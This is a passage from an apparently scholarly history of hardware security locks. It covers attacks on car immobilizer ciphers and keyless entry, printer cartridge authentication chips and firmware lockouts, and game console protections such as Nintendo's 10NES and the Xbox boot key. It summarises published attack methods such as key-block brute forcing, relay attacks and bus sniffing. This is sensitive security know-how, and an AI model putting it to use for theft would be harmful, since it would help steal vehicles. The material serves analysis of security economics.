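Megamos Crypto, which was in many Audis, Fiats, Hondas, Volkswagens and Volvos, used a secret cipher with a 96-bit key. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, got the cipher from the software of the Tango Programmer, a commercial tool for making and programming car keys. They notified the manufacturer in November 2012 and were due to present the work at a conference in August 2013, but withdrew the paper after the High Court in Britain issued an injunction against publishing key sections. It appeared two years later without the definition of one function in the cipher, as a page reproduced in Garcia's slides, *Automotive Cyber Security*, shows.

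The injunction may have kept the attack from some thieves, since extracting a cipher from a program takes more skill than reading a paper. But anyone could buy the program. Police working with the researchers had also told them that cars were already disappearing without explanation, and that the police strongly suspected thieves were using diagnostic tools.

Megamos Crypto used a 96-bit secret key, which would be far too long to find by search in a well-designed cipher. But the cipher kept only 56 bits in its working memory, so an attacker could find those bits and then run the cipher backwards to get the full key. Verdult and colleagues estimated that this would take less than two days on a machine with 120 FPGAs.

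Their second attack took much less work. The transponder stored its secret key in six blocks of 16 bits, and many carmakers had left the memory unlocked or locked it with a publicly known PIN. An attacker could therefore overwrite one block with a guess, leave the other five unchanged, and replay a message recorded from the car. The transponder replied only if its complete key was correct, so a reply confirmed the guess. Each block has 65,536 possible values, so finding the whole key takes at most 6 × 65,536 = 393,216 guesses, compared with up to 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, if all six blocks had to be guessed at once. An attacker could work out the laser cutter's code one byte at a time in a similar way. An improved version of the transponder attack halved the number of attempts and took 30 minutes, and the researchers used it to start several cars.

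Many of the recovered keys began with 32 zeros, apparently because carmakers wanted compatibility with older systems. One German car's key seemed to contain only 24 unpredictable bits.

### Eighty bits that weren't

Texas Instruments introduced DST80 in 2008 to prevent the kind of key search that had defeated DST40. *Dismantling DST80-based Immobiliser Systems* (Wouters, Van den Herrewegen et al., 2020) examined how carmakers chose the keys, and did not present a mathematical shortcut through the cipher.

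The rules for this were in the software of the immobilizer units, which the researchers bought and took apart. The Kia and Hyundai unit had a feature to block reading of its memory, but nobody had switched it on. Toyota's unit was better protected, so the researchers used voltage glitches to turn off the protection. Two successful glitches were enough to extract all the software, while the best previous method needed 15,000.

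A DST80 key has ten bytes. In the Kia and Hyundai cars, four of the bytes were the same in every car, and three more were copies of three others with every bit flipped. That left three bytes, or 24 bits, to guess. At the speed of the 2005 board, trying all 16.8 million possibilities would take about one second. Toyota's system calculated each key from the transponder's serial number and other data that anyone could read by radio, plus three constants that were apparently identical in all its cars, which left nothing to guess.

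Tesla made a different mistake in its 2018 Model S. The key fob's chip still had the old 40-bit mode, and Tesla had not locked the setting that selected it. An attacker could switch the chip to that mode and search for each half of the key separately. This takes 2⁴⁰ + 2⁴⁰ = 2⁴¹ steps instead of 2⁸⁰, and took seconds with large tables prepared in advance. Tesla released a software update that let owners fix their own fobs.

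Few older cars could be repaired this way. Bono and colleagues warned in 2005 that replacing existing car keys would be expensive, and that even new models might take years to get a different cipher. Fourteen years later, Wouters and others found DST40 in new cars from Tesla and McLaren.

Even a random 80-bit key in a correctly configured chip was vulnerable to a side channel, because the chip's power use varied with the key bytes as it loaded them. Wouters and colleagues trained a model on similar chips and then needed only about ten power measurements to reduce the search to roughly 2⁴⁰ keys, as many as DST40 has in total. But the attack required connecting instruments to the chip inside the owner's fob, and most people who have the fob can already take the car.

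### Adding a key

Drivers lose keys, so a garage must be able to add a new one even when no old key is available. The car can't distinguish the garage from a thief who has the right tool.

Garcia describes commercial diagnostic tools that can copy the memory of the car's computer, recover the dealer's code and register a blank transponder. The tools need a connection to the car's data bus but no genuine key. A thief using one doesn't have to know how the cipher works, and replacing the cipher with AES would not necessarily stop the thief, because the car enrols the new key as valid.

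Convenience for garages and owners may also explain the weak keys. Drivers of some Toyota models could add a key by putting it in the ignition and following a precise sequence of actions. Wouters and colleagues point out that this worked only because the car could calculate the new transponder's secret from the transponder's public data. They suspect that carmakers chose such schemes to make keys easy to pair.

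Any lock on equipment that has to be repaired will probably have the same problem. If a part can fail, someone must be authorized to replace it, and an attacker can steal or fake that authorization.

### Behind and beyond the transponder

The exchange between the body computer and the engine computer attracted much less attention than the transponder. Bokslag recorded the messages in his three cars, extracted the computers' software and reconstructed the protocols. He completely broke two of the three, both through the diagnostic port, a standard socket within easy reach of the driver's seat. All three protocols were also in other models from the same companies, including some still in production.

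The third protocol had no obvious weakness, but it came directly from a 1995 transponder. The carmaker had improved the part of the system that researchers wrote papers about by switching to new transponders with AES, but it still used this protocol, more than twenty years old, for the next step.

Thieves can also reprogram the engine computer. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) reports that thieves took about ten years after immobilizers were introduced to find a way to take over the engine's electronics and start a car without its original key. This is much like removing a dongle check, but changing a car's software requires equipment, preparation and access to the car.

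Keyless cars made another attack possible. A keyless car unlocks and starts when it detects the fob nearby, so the driver can leave the fob in a pocket. If the owner is in a restaurant, one thief can stand near her with a radio while another stands by the car with a second radio. The radios pass the car's challenge to the fob and the fob's reply back to the car, which behaves as if the fob were next to it. The thieves never need to learn the secret key, so making it longer doesn't prevent the attack. Francillon and colleagues demonstrated such relay attacks on several cars in 2011. Verdult and colleagues cite their work as evidence that an attacker can intercept some of these signals from at least 100 metres away.

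A challenge-response protocol proves that the right chip replied, but not where the chip is. With an ordinary ignition, the thief would also have to defeat a mechanical lock, but many keyless cars have only a start button. Verdult and colleagues complained that carmakers had removed the metal key without strengthening the cryptography to compensate.

It is hard to know how often thieves use each method, because nobody can examine the computers in a stolen car that has been shipped to another continent. CVMA (2025), an association of carmakers in Canada, attributes much of the recent car theft there to organized groups that export cars. Thefts in Canada had been growing faster than in the US, even though Canada required immobilizers and the US did not. Canadian thefts fell after the authorities put more resources into enforcement, including at the border. Carmakers have an interest in treating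 theft as a problem for the police, but the Canadian experience suggests that an immobilizer does little to stop a professional exporter.

### What happened to theft

Thefts fell after immobilizers became common, but that alone doesn't prove immobilizers caused the drop. Other crimes were falling too, and carmakers were adding better locks and alarms. Newer cars also differ from older ones in ways that affect how often thieves steal them.

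Van Ours and Vollaard used the European rule as a natural experiment. The rule applied to all new cars, whatever their risk of theft, and it took effect quickly. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobilizer rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. For 24 models, they compared theft rates of cars made before and after the immobilizer became standard, adjusting for the age of the car and the year of the theft. Because different models got immobilizers in different years, they could also separate the immobilizer's effect from a general improvement in newer cars.

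Immobilizers fitted as standard reduced a car's risk of theft by about 72%. Some thieves switched to older cars, whose risk rose by about 26%, though this estimate was imprecise. Subtracting that increase from the 72% gave a net reduction of 46%. Van Ours and Vollaard put the overall reduction at 40% in the final version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016). They calculated that preventing one theft required fitting immobilizers to 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in total.

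They also found that cars made up to ten years after the change were about as well protected as the first ones. But their data ended in 2008, before researchers published the fast attack on Hitag2 and around the time thieves were learning to reprogram engines. Their results therefore apply mostly to immobilizers that thieves couldn't yet defeat.

American evidence goes back further, to 1986, when General Motors began fitting some of its most frequently stolen cars with an early immobilizer called PASS-Key. The car read a code from a capsule in the key and compared it with one stored in its computer. It used no challenge-response, so it was very weak by the standards of the cipher researchers.

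*The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) compared these models with similar American cars that didn't get the device. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, annual thefts of new cars fell from 9.5 to 2.1 per thousand in the GM group and only from 4.5 to 4.3 in the other group. A general decline in crime would not easily explain a 78% fall in one group and almost no change in the other. Some thieves may have moved from GM cars to other makes, which would exaggerate the difference, but thefts in the comparison group did not rise overall.

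Farrell goes further and argues that immobilizers caused the whole decline in American car theft, which fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2020. An earlier study had concluded that too few cars had immobilizers early enough to explain the decline. Farrell replies that the study missed cars fitted with them before 1991, which were the ones thieves wanted most. His reply helps answer the objection about timing, but it falls far short of showing that nothing else mattered over thirty years.

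Other estimates are lower. The British government's *Reducing criminal opportunity* credited immobilizers with 25% to 50% of the fall in stolen vehicles up to 2013. *New Car Security and Shifting Vehicle Theft Patterns in Australia* (Kriven and Ziersch, 2007) found that thefts of new cars fell after immobilizers became compulsory. Thefts of older cars also fell, so other researchers attributed only about half of the overall decline to immobilizers. Farrell responds that Australia also had a programme to fit immobilizers to older cars. The size of the effect is uncertain, but a 2015 review that Farrell cites found reductions in theft in 15 of 16 studies.

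Kia and Hyundai unintentionally tested what happens without immobilizers by selling many cars in the US without them until about 2021. Videos on social media then showed how easy these cars were to start, and thefts soared, many of them by teenagers. The Kia and Hyundai immobilizers that Wouters and colleagues broke used keys with only 24 secret bits, but even these would probably have stopped most people who had learned to steal cars from a short video.

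### Why a broken lock still helped

Suppose a city has 90 joyriders who each steal ten cars a year and five professionals who each steal twenty. The joyriders commit 900 of the 1,000 thefts. Every car then gets an immobilizer. The professionals buy a tool that defeats it, but the joyriders don't, and they stop stealing cars. Thefts fall by 90%, to 100 a year, even though the immobilizer stopped nobody who made a serious effort to defeat it.

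The invented numbers are exaggerated, but real thefts changed in the same direction. The 2015 review found that immobilizers mostly had a larger effect on temporary thefts, in which the police later recover the car, than on permanent ones. Joyriders account for many temporary thefts. Professional thieves had other methods even before they could defeat the electronics. Van Ours and Vollaard mention stealing keys from homes, changing rooms and jackets in restaurants, or taking the car away on a flatbed truck. All of these take more time or are riskier than hot-wiring.

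Applying an attack to another car also takes much more work than copying a cracked program. In the formula F/N + v, the cost of discovering the attack, F, is spread over many thefts once someone sells a tool to many thieves. But v still includes finding a suitable car, getting close to it or its owner, starting it without being noticed, and disposing of it afterwards. The thief risks being caught each time, a risk that someone trying to unlock a thousand devices in his own building doesn't face.

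This is why the theft figures and the cipher papers don't contradict each other. The researchers repeatedly showed that a skilled person could start the car, while the economists and criminologists counted how many people actually did. That count matters more to a carmaker or an insurer, since a car that only one thief in twenty can steal is much safer than one that anybody can. A low count would be less reassuring if the lock existed mainly to stop the one thief who can defeat it.

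Canada is considering stricter immobilizer rules that could make new cars harder to steal from 2028, according to RATES.CA's *Proposed changes to motor vehicle safety regulations means cars could be harder to steal in 2028*. Insurers may need three to five years of claims to measure the effect, and cars already on the road will keep their current immobilizers.

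## How far did chips keep rival printer cartridges out?

Unlike car thieves, the businesses that defeated printer cartridge chips worked openly and exhibited at trade shows. One of them, Static Control Components of North Carolina, had about 1,000 employees. It advertised that its chip broke the "secret code" of the printer maker Lexmark, according to the US appeals court ruling in *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2004).

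The printer is the host, and the security part is a small chip on the cartridge. The printer reads the chip and prints only if it accepts it. The attacker is the company that makes the chip for a cheaper rival cartridge, and the printer's owner only has to buy that cartridge.

Printer makers use these chips because they sell printers cheaply and earn the money back on ink and toner. *Copyright and DRM* traces this strategy to King Camp Gillette's disposable razor blade of 1895, and notes that games consoles used it before printers did. The strategy leaves rivals plenty of room to undercut the maker. Remanufactured cartridges (used originals refilled by another company) usually cost 60–70% less than new ones from HP, according to *Следующий принтер не будет использовать картриджи, и главная причина — сама HP* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра.

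A cracked program costs nothing to copy, but every rival cartridge needs its own chip, so v in the formula F/N + v includes the price of that chip. The total can still be small if N is large. Suppose a rival company spends $2 million working out how a chip behaves (F), sells 4 million copies of the chip (N), and makes each one for $1 (v). The lock then adds $1.50 to the cost of a cartridge that might sell for $30 less than the original.

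### What the printer checks

The crudest design is a fuse. Cybowski (2022), in *Methods of Implementation and Operation of Hardware DRM Protection*, explains that the printer checks whether current can flow through the fuse, then burns it out and starts counting pages. A refiller can reuse the cartridge by fitting a new fuse.

Cartridge chips first appeared in the Xerox N24, which Anderson dates to 1996. A refiller's manual on ManualsHive gives the printer's release date as April 1997 and lists an error message, "Print Cartridge OEM ID Mismatch", that appeared when the cartridge had the wrong chip. Several other companies sold printers with the same engine under their own names, so the printer was presumably checking the cartridge's brand.

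Many later chips were simple memories. The printer read the chip's data, printed only if the data was valid, and then updated it with the number of pages printed and the toner used. Cybowski examined three printers and found that two of them used an ordinary 256-byte memory chip that anyone can buy. By comparing the data before and after printing test pages, he worked out which bytes recorded the toner level. He then built a small device that reset the level to full. On one printer, he could also change a few bytes to make the printer treat a half-filled "starter" cartridge as a standard one.

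The third printer had a custom-made chip, the type that Cybowski ranks as hardest to defeat. But this chip also only stored numbers, which anybody could overwrite after working out its slightly unusual communication protocol. He learned what some of the chip's contacts did from a patent on them. The designs he defeated were in 60 printer models, and he needed no specialized equipment.

Lexmark's chips show the change from stored data to cryptography. Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount to businesses that agreed to use them once and return them. It then added a chip to enforce the agreement, in 1999 according to ENX Magazine. Static Control Components told a court in its *Memorandum in Opposition to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that these first chips had no authentication, and that it and other competitors soon found a way around them.

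The next generation, for the T520 and T620 series, had two checks. In the first, the chip and the printer each calculated a code from data in the chip's memory, using a public algorithm, SHA-1. If the codes differed, the printer displayed an error and would not print. Static Control's advertising pointed out that trying every 8-byte combination would take years. At the speed of the board that broke the DST40 car key, trying all 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) would take more than 36,000 years. Static Control reverse-engineered the chip instead.

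For the second check, the printer downloaded a program from the chip, which it used to estimate how much toner was left. The printer calculated a checksum from the program's bytes and stopped if the result did not match a value stored elsewhere on the chip. The chip therefore supplied something the printer really used, which is usually a good idea. But the program was only 37 or 55 bytes long, depending on the model, and Lexmark had not encrypted it, so Static Control was able to copy it exactly.

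Static Control learned of these chips around May 2001 and showed a compatible one in October 2002, about 17 months later.

Newer chips have encrypted memory or custom circuits. A rival can look for the secret through a side channel or by opening the chip, which takes laboratory equipment. Cybowski also lists analysing the printer's firmware, which may contain the key, as some dongle-protected programs do. These chips still took more work to copy. Static Control's technical director writes in RTM World's *Chips and Firmware Updates and Lock Out Strategies* that the chip for the Lexmark T650 had many layers of security and took significant effort to reverse-engineer. Static Control released its replacement in 2011.

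Some inkjet cartridges have the chip built into the print head, the part that sprays the ink. Cybowski found that for new printers using these cartridges, the only substitutes were often refilled originals. A rival who had copied the chip's secrets would still have to manufacture a print head. This design is about as close as cartridges come to an on-die lock, and much of its strength comes from how hard the print head is to make.

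### Copying a chip or borrowing one

A company that wants to sell ink without the printer maker's approval can copy the chip, as Static Control did.

A rival cartridge maker can also take a genuine chip from a used cartridge. HP allows this under Dynamic Security, its system for rejecting rival cartridges. In 2016 it said that even a cloned cartridge would work if it had an original HP chip, according to TechPowerUp. A reused chip passes every cryptographic test because it is genuine, but it may also contain a record that its cartridge is empty. RTM World's *Dastardly Killer Chips Used for Good as Well as Evil* explains that early Epson chips could be reset to full, but later ones could not. HP also has an optional setting called Cartridge Protection, which permanently ties a toner cartridge to the first printer that uses it.

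An interposer, a circuit placed between the cartridge and the printer, gets around the record. Hackaday's *Man-in-the-Middle PCB Unlocks HP Ink Cartridges* (September 2024) described a refilled HP cartridge that Jay Summet had shown in a video. A thin, flexible circuit board lay over the cartridge's contacts, and the board's own small chip sat in a hollow milled into the plastic. Hackaday only presumed that the board was feeding the printer false information. Morales writes in *HP ink cartridge DRM bypass demonstrated using physical man-in-the-middle-attack* that the refiller had added the board to alter the signal that told the printer the cartridge had reached its page limit. The Recycler's *Hackers bypass HP's cartridge restrictions using DIY PCB* (2024) instead credits Summet with developing the board.

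If Morales is right, the messages for a cartridge with a limit of 400 pages would look something like this:

| | Genuine chip sends | Printer receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof of identity** | Correct reply | The same correct reply |
| **Pages printed** | 400 of 400 | 12 of 400 |

The genuine chip does the cryptography, so the interposer does not need the secret key. The interposer passes on the chip's reply unchanged and alters only the page count, so a longer key would not help, just as it would not stop the relay attack on keyless cars.

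HP could prevent this particular attack by having the chip calculate a fresh code over the page count as well, so that the printer would detect any change an interposer made to the number. The interposer might still block the messages that increase the count, much as pay-TV pirates blocked the messages that cancelled their channels. The printer would then have to read the count back after each job and stop if the count had not risen.

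All of this would still only test the chip. A correct reply shows that HP made the chip, but not who made the ink.

### Lexmark goes to court

Lexmark sued Static Control in December 2002, partly for copyright infringement, because Static Control had copied the toner program, and partly under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The act bans selling products that get around technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Congress had films and music in mind, but printers also contain copyrighted software.

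The trial court agreed with Lexmark and ordered Static Control to stop selling the chip. *Court Battle is Over More Than Printer Ink* (Brooks, 2003) dates the order to late February 2003. The appeal court overturned it on 26 October 2004, so the order kept this chip off the market for about 20 months, longer than the cryptography had.

The two courts disagreed about whether Lexmark's check controlled access to the printer's software. The trial court decided that it did, because it took "access" to mean being able to make use of the software (Stanford CIS, 2004), and the check could stop the printer from working. The appeal court held that buying the printer gives someone access to the software, according to a summary on Mondaq. Anyone who owned the printer could read the software directly from its memory, with or without an approved cartridge. In the terms used for dongles, Lexmark had a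 presence check, and the appeal court would not treat that as equivalent to encrypting the program.

The second check hurt Lexmark's copyright claim. The printer stopped if a single byte of the toner program changed, so the court treated the program as part of the lock, which a rival had to copy to be compatible. Lexmark argued that Static Control could have found a different program that worked, but the court accepted evidence that finding one by trial and error would have been computationally impossible.

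One of the judges, Gilbert Merritt, wanted to go further. In an opinion quoted by Scrivener's Error (2004), he wrote that companies should not be able to get a monopoly on manufactured goods by repeating Lexmark's scheme with a longer and more creative toner program.

The appeal decided only whether to keep the temporary order, and the litigation continued for years. According to a later Sixth Circuit ruling (2012), Static Control had meanwhile redesigned its chips and sued to have the new ones declared lawful. But together with a similar case about garage door openers, the 2004 decision settled the main question in the US. Anderson describes the result as a free market for cryptologists, in which a printer maker may hire the best people it can find to design a chip and its rivals may do the same to break it.

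### New rules for old printers

Printer makers can often change the lock over the internet in printers they sold years ago. A dongle maker whose design fails, by contrast, has to persuade software companies to change their programs, and a carmaker can rarely replace the keys in old cars.

HP used an update to block rival ink cartridges on a large scale in 2016. It delivered the update in March, but the blocking began only on 13 September, according to BornCity's *HP OfficeJet Pro 9010* (2025). Static Control calls such delayed updates time bombs. The delay leaves months for the update to reach printers before anyone has a reason to refuse it, and a rival who tests its cartridges in the meantime may find nothing wrong. After an outcry, HP admitted that it should have explained itself better and promised an optional update, which owners had to install themselves, to remove the block, Fortune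 (2016) reported.

A firmware update can block a rival's chip without blocking the printer maker's own only if the two behave differently. HP can't recall the genuine cartridges already in shops or with customers, so those cartridges must pass any new test. A rival chip that copies only the behaviour the old firmware checked may fail the new test, but a more complete copy leaves HP fewer differences to test for.

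Two firmware updates in March 2020 differed in how many rival chips they stopped. Lexmark released one on 5 March that reportedly stopped some rival cartridges, but The Recycler's *Static Control chips beat the latest Lexmark firmware update* (2020) relayed Static Control's announcement that its existing chips still worked. HP released the other at 5 p.m. on 17 March. It stopped every compatible chip on the market for one series of cartridges, according to The Recycler's *Apex chips beat HP's latest firmware update* (2020). Apex, another maker of replacement chips, noticed the update on 18 March and launched a working chip the next day. Static Control was shipping working chips by 26 March, as The Recycler's *Static chips work after latest HP update* (2020) reported.

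These dates come from announcements by the companies, which had reason to appear fast. But even if the real delay was two weeks instead of two days, it was far shorter than the 17 months Static Control needed for Lexmark's new chip, because a company that already understands a chip only has to find out what has changed.

Apex also had a system for updating chips it had already sold, so both it and HP could update their products after sale. But a customer with an outdated cartridge at home would probably just see an error message. HP's update did not affect a rival cartridge already in a printer, but it caused a problem when the owner put in the next one.

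Printer owners can also refuse updates. Static Control advises them to turn off automatic updates, allow the printer to go back to older firmware, and keep a copy of a version that works. HP can get around some of these precautions with a toner cartridge, described by The Recycler, whose chip carries an update into the printer without an internet connection. Компьютерра calls going back to older firmware almost impossible on HP printers, but *Should You Update Your Printer's Firmware?* (Ortiz, 2026) still suggests trying it and mentions an Epson owner for whom it worked.

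Ortiz advises against updating a printer that works, unless it has connection or security problems. This is awkward for a maker that also uses updates to fix security flaws. If customers learn that an update may disable something they have paid for, some will stop installing updates altogether.

In March 2025 heise online's *HP* reported that some LaserJet printers were rejecting HP's own cartridges after an update. A stricter test is more likely to reject genuine parts.

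HP has continued anyway. The remanufacturers' trade association says an update on 29 January 2026 disabled some remanufactured cartridges in 11 printer models (RTM World, *I-ITC Claims HP Firmware Update Disabled Select Cartridges*). TechSpot noted that one of the models was almost nine years old. Few dongle or car locks could have been made stricter that long after the sale.

The association's director told Ars Technica that only HP used updates this way, though Ortiz also cites complaints from owners of Brother and Canon printers. The association also argued that the update conflicted with EPEAT 2.0, an environmental standard that took effect in December 2025. It requires printer makers either to avoid disabling remanufactured cartridges or to make sure customers can get approved ones. By the time of TechSpot's report, 163 products had registered under the standard, none of them printers.

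### When the maker runs out of chips

In 2022, a worldwide semiconductor shortage forced Canon to ship cartridges without chips, according to Static Control's technical director. Canon's own lock then made the affected office printers display warnings about these cartridges, so Canon told its customers how to dismiss the warnings.

Canon weakened the check itself, without any attack, because it could not get enough security chips and did not want to leave paying customers unable to print. This was easy because these printers let the user continue after a warning. If they had needed a secret key from the chip to work, Canon would have had to release new firmware or stop supplying toner. The episode also undermined the argument that printers need the chips for security, since Canon's printers had evidently worked without them.

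Anderson gives an example from the Covid pandemic in which the maker kept its lock in place. Some hospitals ran short of batteries for 3M respirators, which worked only with batteries that had an authentication chip. The batteries cost about $5 to make and sold for more than $200. Hospitals would have paid that, but China had nationalized the factory, and 3M would not give other suppliers the keys. The lock kept other suppliers' batteries out, and medical staff went without equipment.

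### What the chips were worth

When chips first appeared, rivals had no replacements for them. RTM World's *Static Control* credits Pacific Office Solutions with the first replacement chip for remanufacturers, in 2002. David Gibbons, who once ran a remanufacturing business, writes in RTM World's *Using Chip Technology to Control Consumer Choice* that this chip revived the whole industry. He puts the rivals' worldwide share at 10% of colour cartridges and up to 30% of monochrome ones, and at more than 60% in some countries, such as India, China and Russia.

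Gibbons gives no source for these figures and campaigns for the rivals' side, so they are only a rough guide. We also can't tell from them how much of the printer makers' share was due to chips, because some customers would have bought the original brand anyway, out of habit or worry about print quality. Rivals had 10% of the market in some countries and 60% in others, although the same kinds of chip were presumably in use in both, which suggests that price and local habits mattered a great deal. The figures do make clear that the chips did not shut rivals out for good.

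A temporary lock can still pay for itself. Suppose a maker earns an extra $30 each time a customer buys its cartridge instead of a rival's, and rivals would otherwise sell 20,000 cartridges a month. Keeping them out for 17 months is worth 20,000 × 17 × $30, or $10.2 million. On the same assumptions, an update that rivals overcome in two days is worth only about $40,000, unless it also makes customers wary of buying rival cartridges again.

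One such customer, a reader commenting on Hackaday's article, had a replacement cartridge that stopped working after an update. He found that if he unplugged the printer and reinserted the cartridge, the printer took about 20 seconds to reject it, so he saved up his documents and printed them in that time. Despite this workaround, he planned to buy an HP cartridge next time, because he printed only about 20 pages a month and 40 euros a year seemed acceptable to him.

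## How were game consoles broken through their circuit boards?

Console makers use much the same pricing as printer makers. They sell the console cheaply and take a share of every game, so they lose money when owners play copied games or when publishers sell games without paying. Atari could prevent neither on its 2600 console, released in 1977, because it ran any cartridge that fitted. Some Atari engineers left to found Activision and sold games for the console. The Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) of 1985 was the first console with a serious lock.

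### Nintendo's matching chips

Prado, in *Breaking the console*, a history of console security, explains that the NES and every licensed cartridge contained the same small processor running the same program, called 10NES. The two chips started in step, and each generated the same random-looking series of bits. The console's chip compared the cartridge's bits with its own. If they differed, it pulled the console's reset line low, which restarted the console about once a second and made the screen blink. With invented bits:

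```
console chip:      1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0
licensed game:     1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0   console keeps running
unlicensed game:   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0   console resets
```

The lock had no secret key, so anyone who knew the program could make a chip that passed. Its security depended on nobody being able to read the program out of the silicon.

Atari Games, one of the companies left after the original Atari split up, started trying to defeat Nintendo's console lock in 1986. According to the appeal court's opinion in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* (Rader, 1992), Atari's engineers first monitored the messages between the chips, but couldn't work out the program from them. They then peeled the chips chemically, layer by layer, and examined them under a microscope, but this wasn't enough either. In December 1987 Atari took a licence from Nintendo, under which it could release only five new games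 a year and Nintendo would make the cartridges.

The US Copyright Office had a copy of the program because Nintendo had registered it. In early 1988 Atari's lawyer asked for it, stating that Atari needed it to defend itself in a lawsuit that did not exist. Atari's engineers used the copy to correct errors in their handwritten transcription of the chip's ones and zeros. They then wrote their own program, Rabbit, for a different, faster processor, and had to add pauses to keep it in step with the console. The MIT Press Reader's *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death* dates the defeat of the lock to 1989.

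The court upheld a temporary order against Atari for copyright infringement. Nintendo's expert had testified that many different programs could have unlocked the console. A court later accepted the opposite about Lexmark's toner program. The chip had resisted a well-funded company for about two years, and the secret got out through an office that kept a second copy.

Others defeated the lock without the secret. Hobbyists opened the console and cut a pin on its lockout chip so that the chip could no longer reset the console. Some unlicensed manufacturers used a voltage spike to shut the chip down before it could pull the reset line. This presumably suited them better than cutting a pin, because their customers didn't have to open the console. Both attacks worked because the chip controlled the console through a single wire, and the console ran normally if nothing pulled on that wire. Nintendo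 nevertheless refined the same approach for its next two cartridge consoles.

### Why MagicGate took longer to copy

Sony's first PlayStation (1994) checked each compact disc for a signal near its inner edge that ordinary disc writers couldn't reproduce. Within a year there were dozens of designs for modchips, small chips that owners soldered to the console's circuit board to imitate this signal. The PlayStation 2 (2000) had a stronger disc check, but modchips defeated that too.

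Sony's lock on PlayStation 2 accessories was much harder to break. Sony charged high prices for extra memory cards and required other manufacturers to pay a royalty. Its system, MagicGate, was a challenge-response protocol between the console's graphics chip and a small chip in each genuine accessory. According to *Tamper Resistance*, rival accessory makers needed several years and millions of dollars to match it. The protocol was simple, so it had few mistakes to find, and randomized, so attackers learned nothing by repeating an exchange. In the console, the circuit was hidden among the many other transistors of a large chip. An accessory's small chip has too few transistors to hide the circuit this way, so a designer has to protect it with a metal shield and a deliberately confusing layout.

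The console's two locks faced different attackers. A modchip could bypass the check because its buyer had agreed to have the console altered. A company selling memory cards in shops needed them to work in millions of unaltered consoles, so it had to learn the secret instead. As with cartridge chips, a large enough business could still spread the cost of learning it over its sales.

### The key on the Xbox's circuit board

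Microsoft built the first Xbox, released in late 2001, largely from ordinary PC parts and sold it at a loss. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) lists three things Microsoft wanted to prevent: copied games, unlicensed software, and people using the console as a cheap computer running the free operating system Linux. Microsoft meant a single lock to stop all three, which gave three groups of attackers a reason to work together. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, so that console had fewer opponents.

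The Xbox started in stages, each of which was supposed to check the next:

```
hidden boot code  -->  second loader  -->  Windows kernel  -->  game
(support chip)         (flash memory)      (flash memory)       (disc)
```

An owner could rewrite or replace the flash memory, so the first stage of the startup code had to be somewhere else. The best place was inside the main processor, but Microsoft would then have needed a custom processor instead of a cheap standard one. It put the code in the southbridge, a support chip that connects the processor to the disc drive and other devices. Every time the console started, the processor fetched this code unencrypted over the circuit board's wires, including the key for decrypting the second loader.

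Microsoft knew about the exposed wires. But the wires carried data so fast that the company's developers thought nobody could read it, as a former employee confirmed to Steil.

Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, extracted the secret key from Microsoft's Xbox within about half a year of the console's release. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) describes the options he considered. Opening the southbridge chip would have required an electron microscope and equipment for stripping the chip layer by layer. Tapping the main memory would have meant connecting to 128 data wires, using adapters that cost about $2,400 in total, and the key might never have passed through it. He instead tapped the connection from the southbridge, which had only ten signals, laid out in parallel lines, and Microsoft had printed labels next to some of them.

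This connection carried 400 million bytes a second. A commercial analyser for it cost at least $25,000, so Huang made his own. He soldered a $33 custom board onto the wires and connected it to an FPGA, a type of configurable chip that researchers also used to search for the cryptographic keys in car immobilizers. A suitable FPGA cost about $50, though he already had a board with one from his thesis work. The total of about $83 leaves out his time, his skill and the use of the MIT laboratory, but it still shows that Microsoft had badly misjudged what an amateur could afford.

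Huang couldn't tell from the recording which 16 bytes were the key, so he tried each run of 16 consecutive bytes until the decrypted result looked like a program. A 512-byte block contains only 497 such runs, so the search took almost no time, even though nobody could have guessed a 128-bit key.

He had earlier lost time on a plausible but wrong version of the boot code in the flash memory. When he overwrote it and the Xbox still started, he realized that the real code was elsewhere. He thought the wrong version was a deliberate decoy, but according to Steil it was an old version that Microsoft's tools had included by accident.

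### A check that checked nothing

The key let attackers read the second loader. They still had to get past the hidden code's authenticity check to run an altered version.

The hidden code had to fit into 512 bytes, which left no room for a proper check. It decrypted the loader and accepted it if the last four bytes had the expected value. This can work with a cipher in which each decrypted byte affects how the following bytes decrypt, because any change then garbles everything after it, including the last four bytes. Microsoft had used such a cipher, RC5, in an earlier version, but then switched to RC4, which decrypts each byte independently.

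Suppose the loader is a short message that must end in "OK", and an attacker changes one word:

| | Decrypted message | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | RUN SIGNED GAMES OK | Yes |
| **Altered, cipher with feedback** | RUN C8#kV2 q!Z0e 7x | No |
| **Altered, RC4** | RUN COPIED GAMES OK | Yes |

With RC4, attackers could change any part of the loader except its ending. Modchips soon appeared that replaced the loader or altered it on its way to the processor. The first needed 31 soldered wires. Then attackers noticed that if the console found no flash memory, it looked for a program on another connection. Microsoft had left this connection active because the factory used it to load software onto new consoles. Modchips that used it needed only nine wires.

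Microsoft responded by changing the key and the check. The new key didn't help because it travelled to the processor over the same wires as the old one, so anyone with Huang's equipment could read it the same way. Every new console contained the same key, so only one person had to read it.

The new check was based on a cipher called TEA, probably because it was small enough to fit. Harrison and colleagues call it an exceptionally poor choice, because flipping certain pairs of bits in the input doesn't change TEA's result. Attackers flipped a pair that changed the address of the next instruction, which sent the processor to their own code.

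Huang advised trusting no wire on the board and using a digital signature. An owner who read everything the processor received could then study the software but couldn't produce an altered version with a valid signature. However, the necessary code wouldn't fit into 512 bytes. Huang thought encrypting the data on the wires would be worse, because they were idle more than 90% of the time and encryption would keep them constantly busy, using over ten times as much power.

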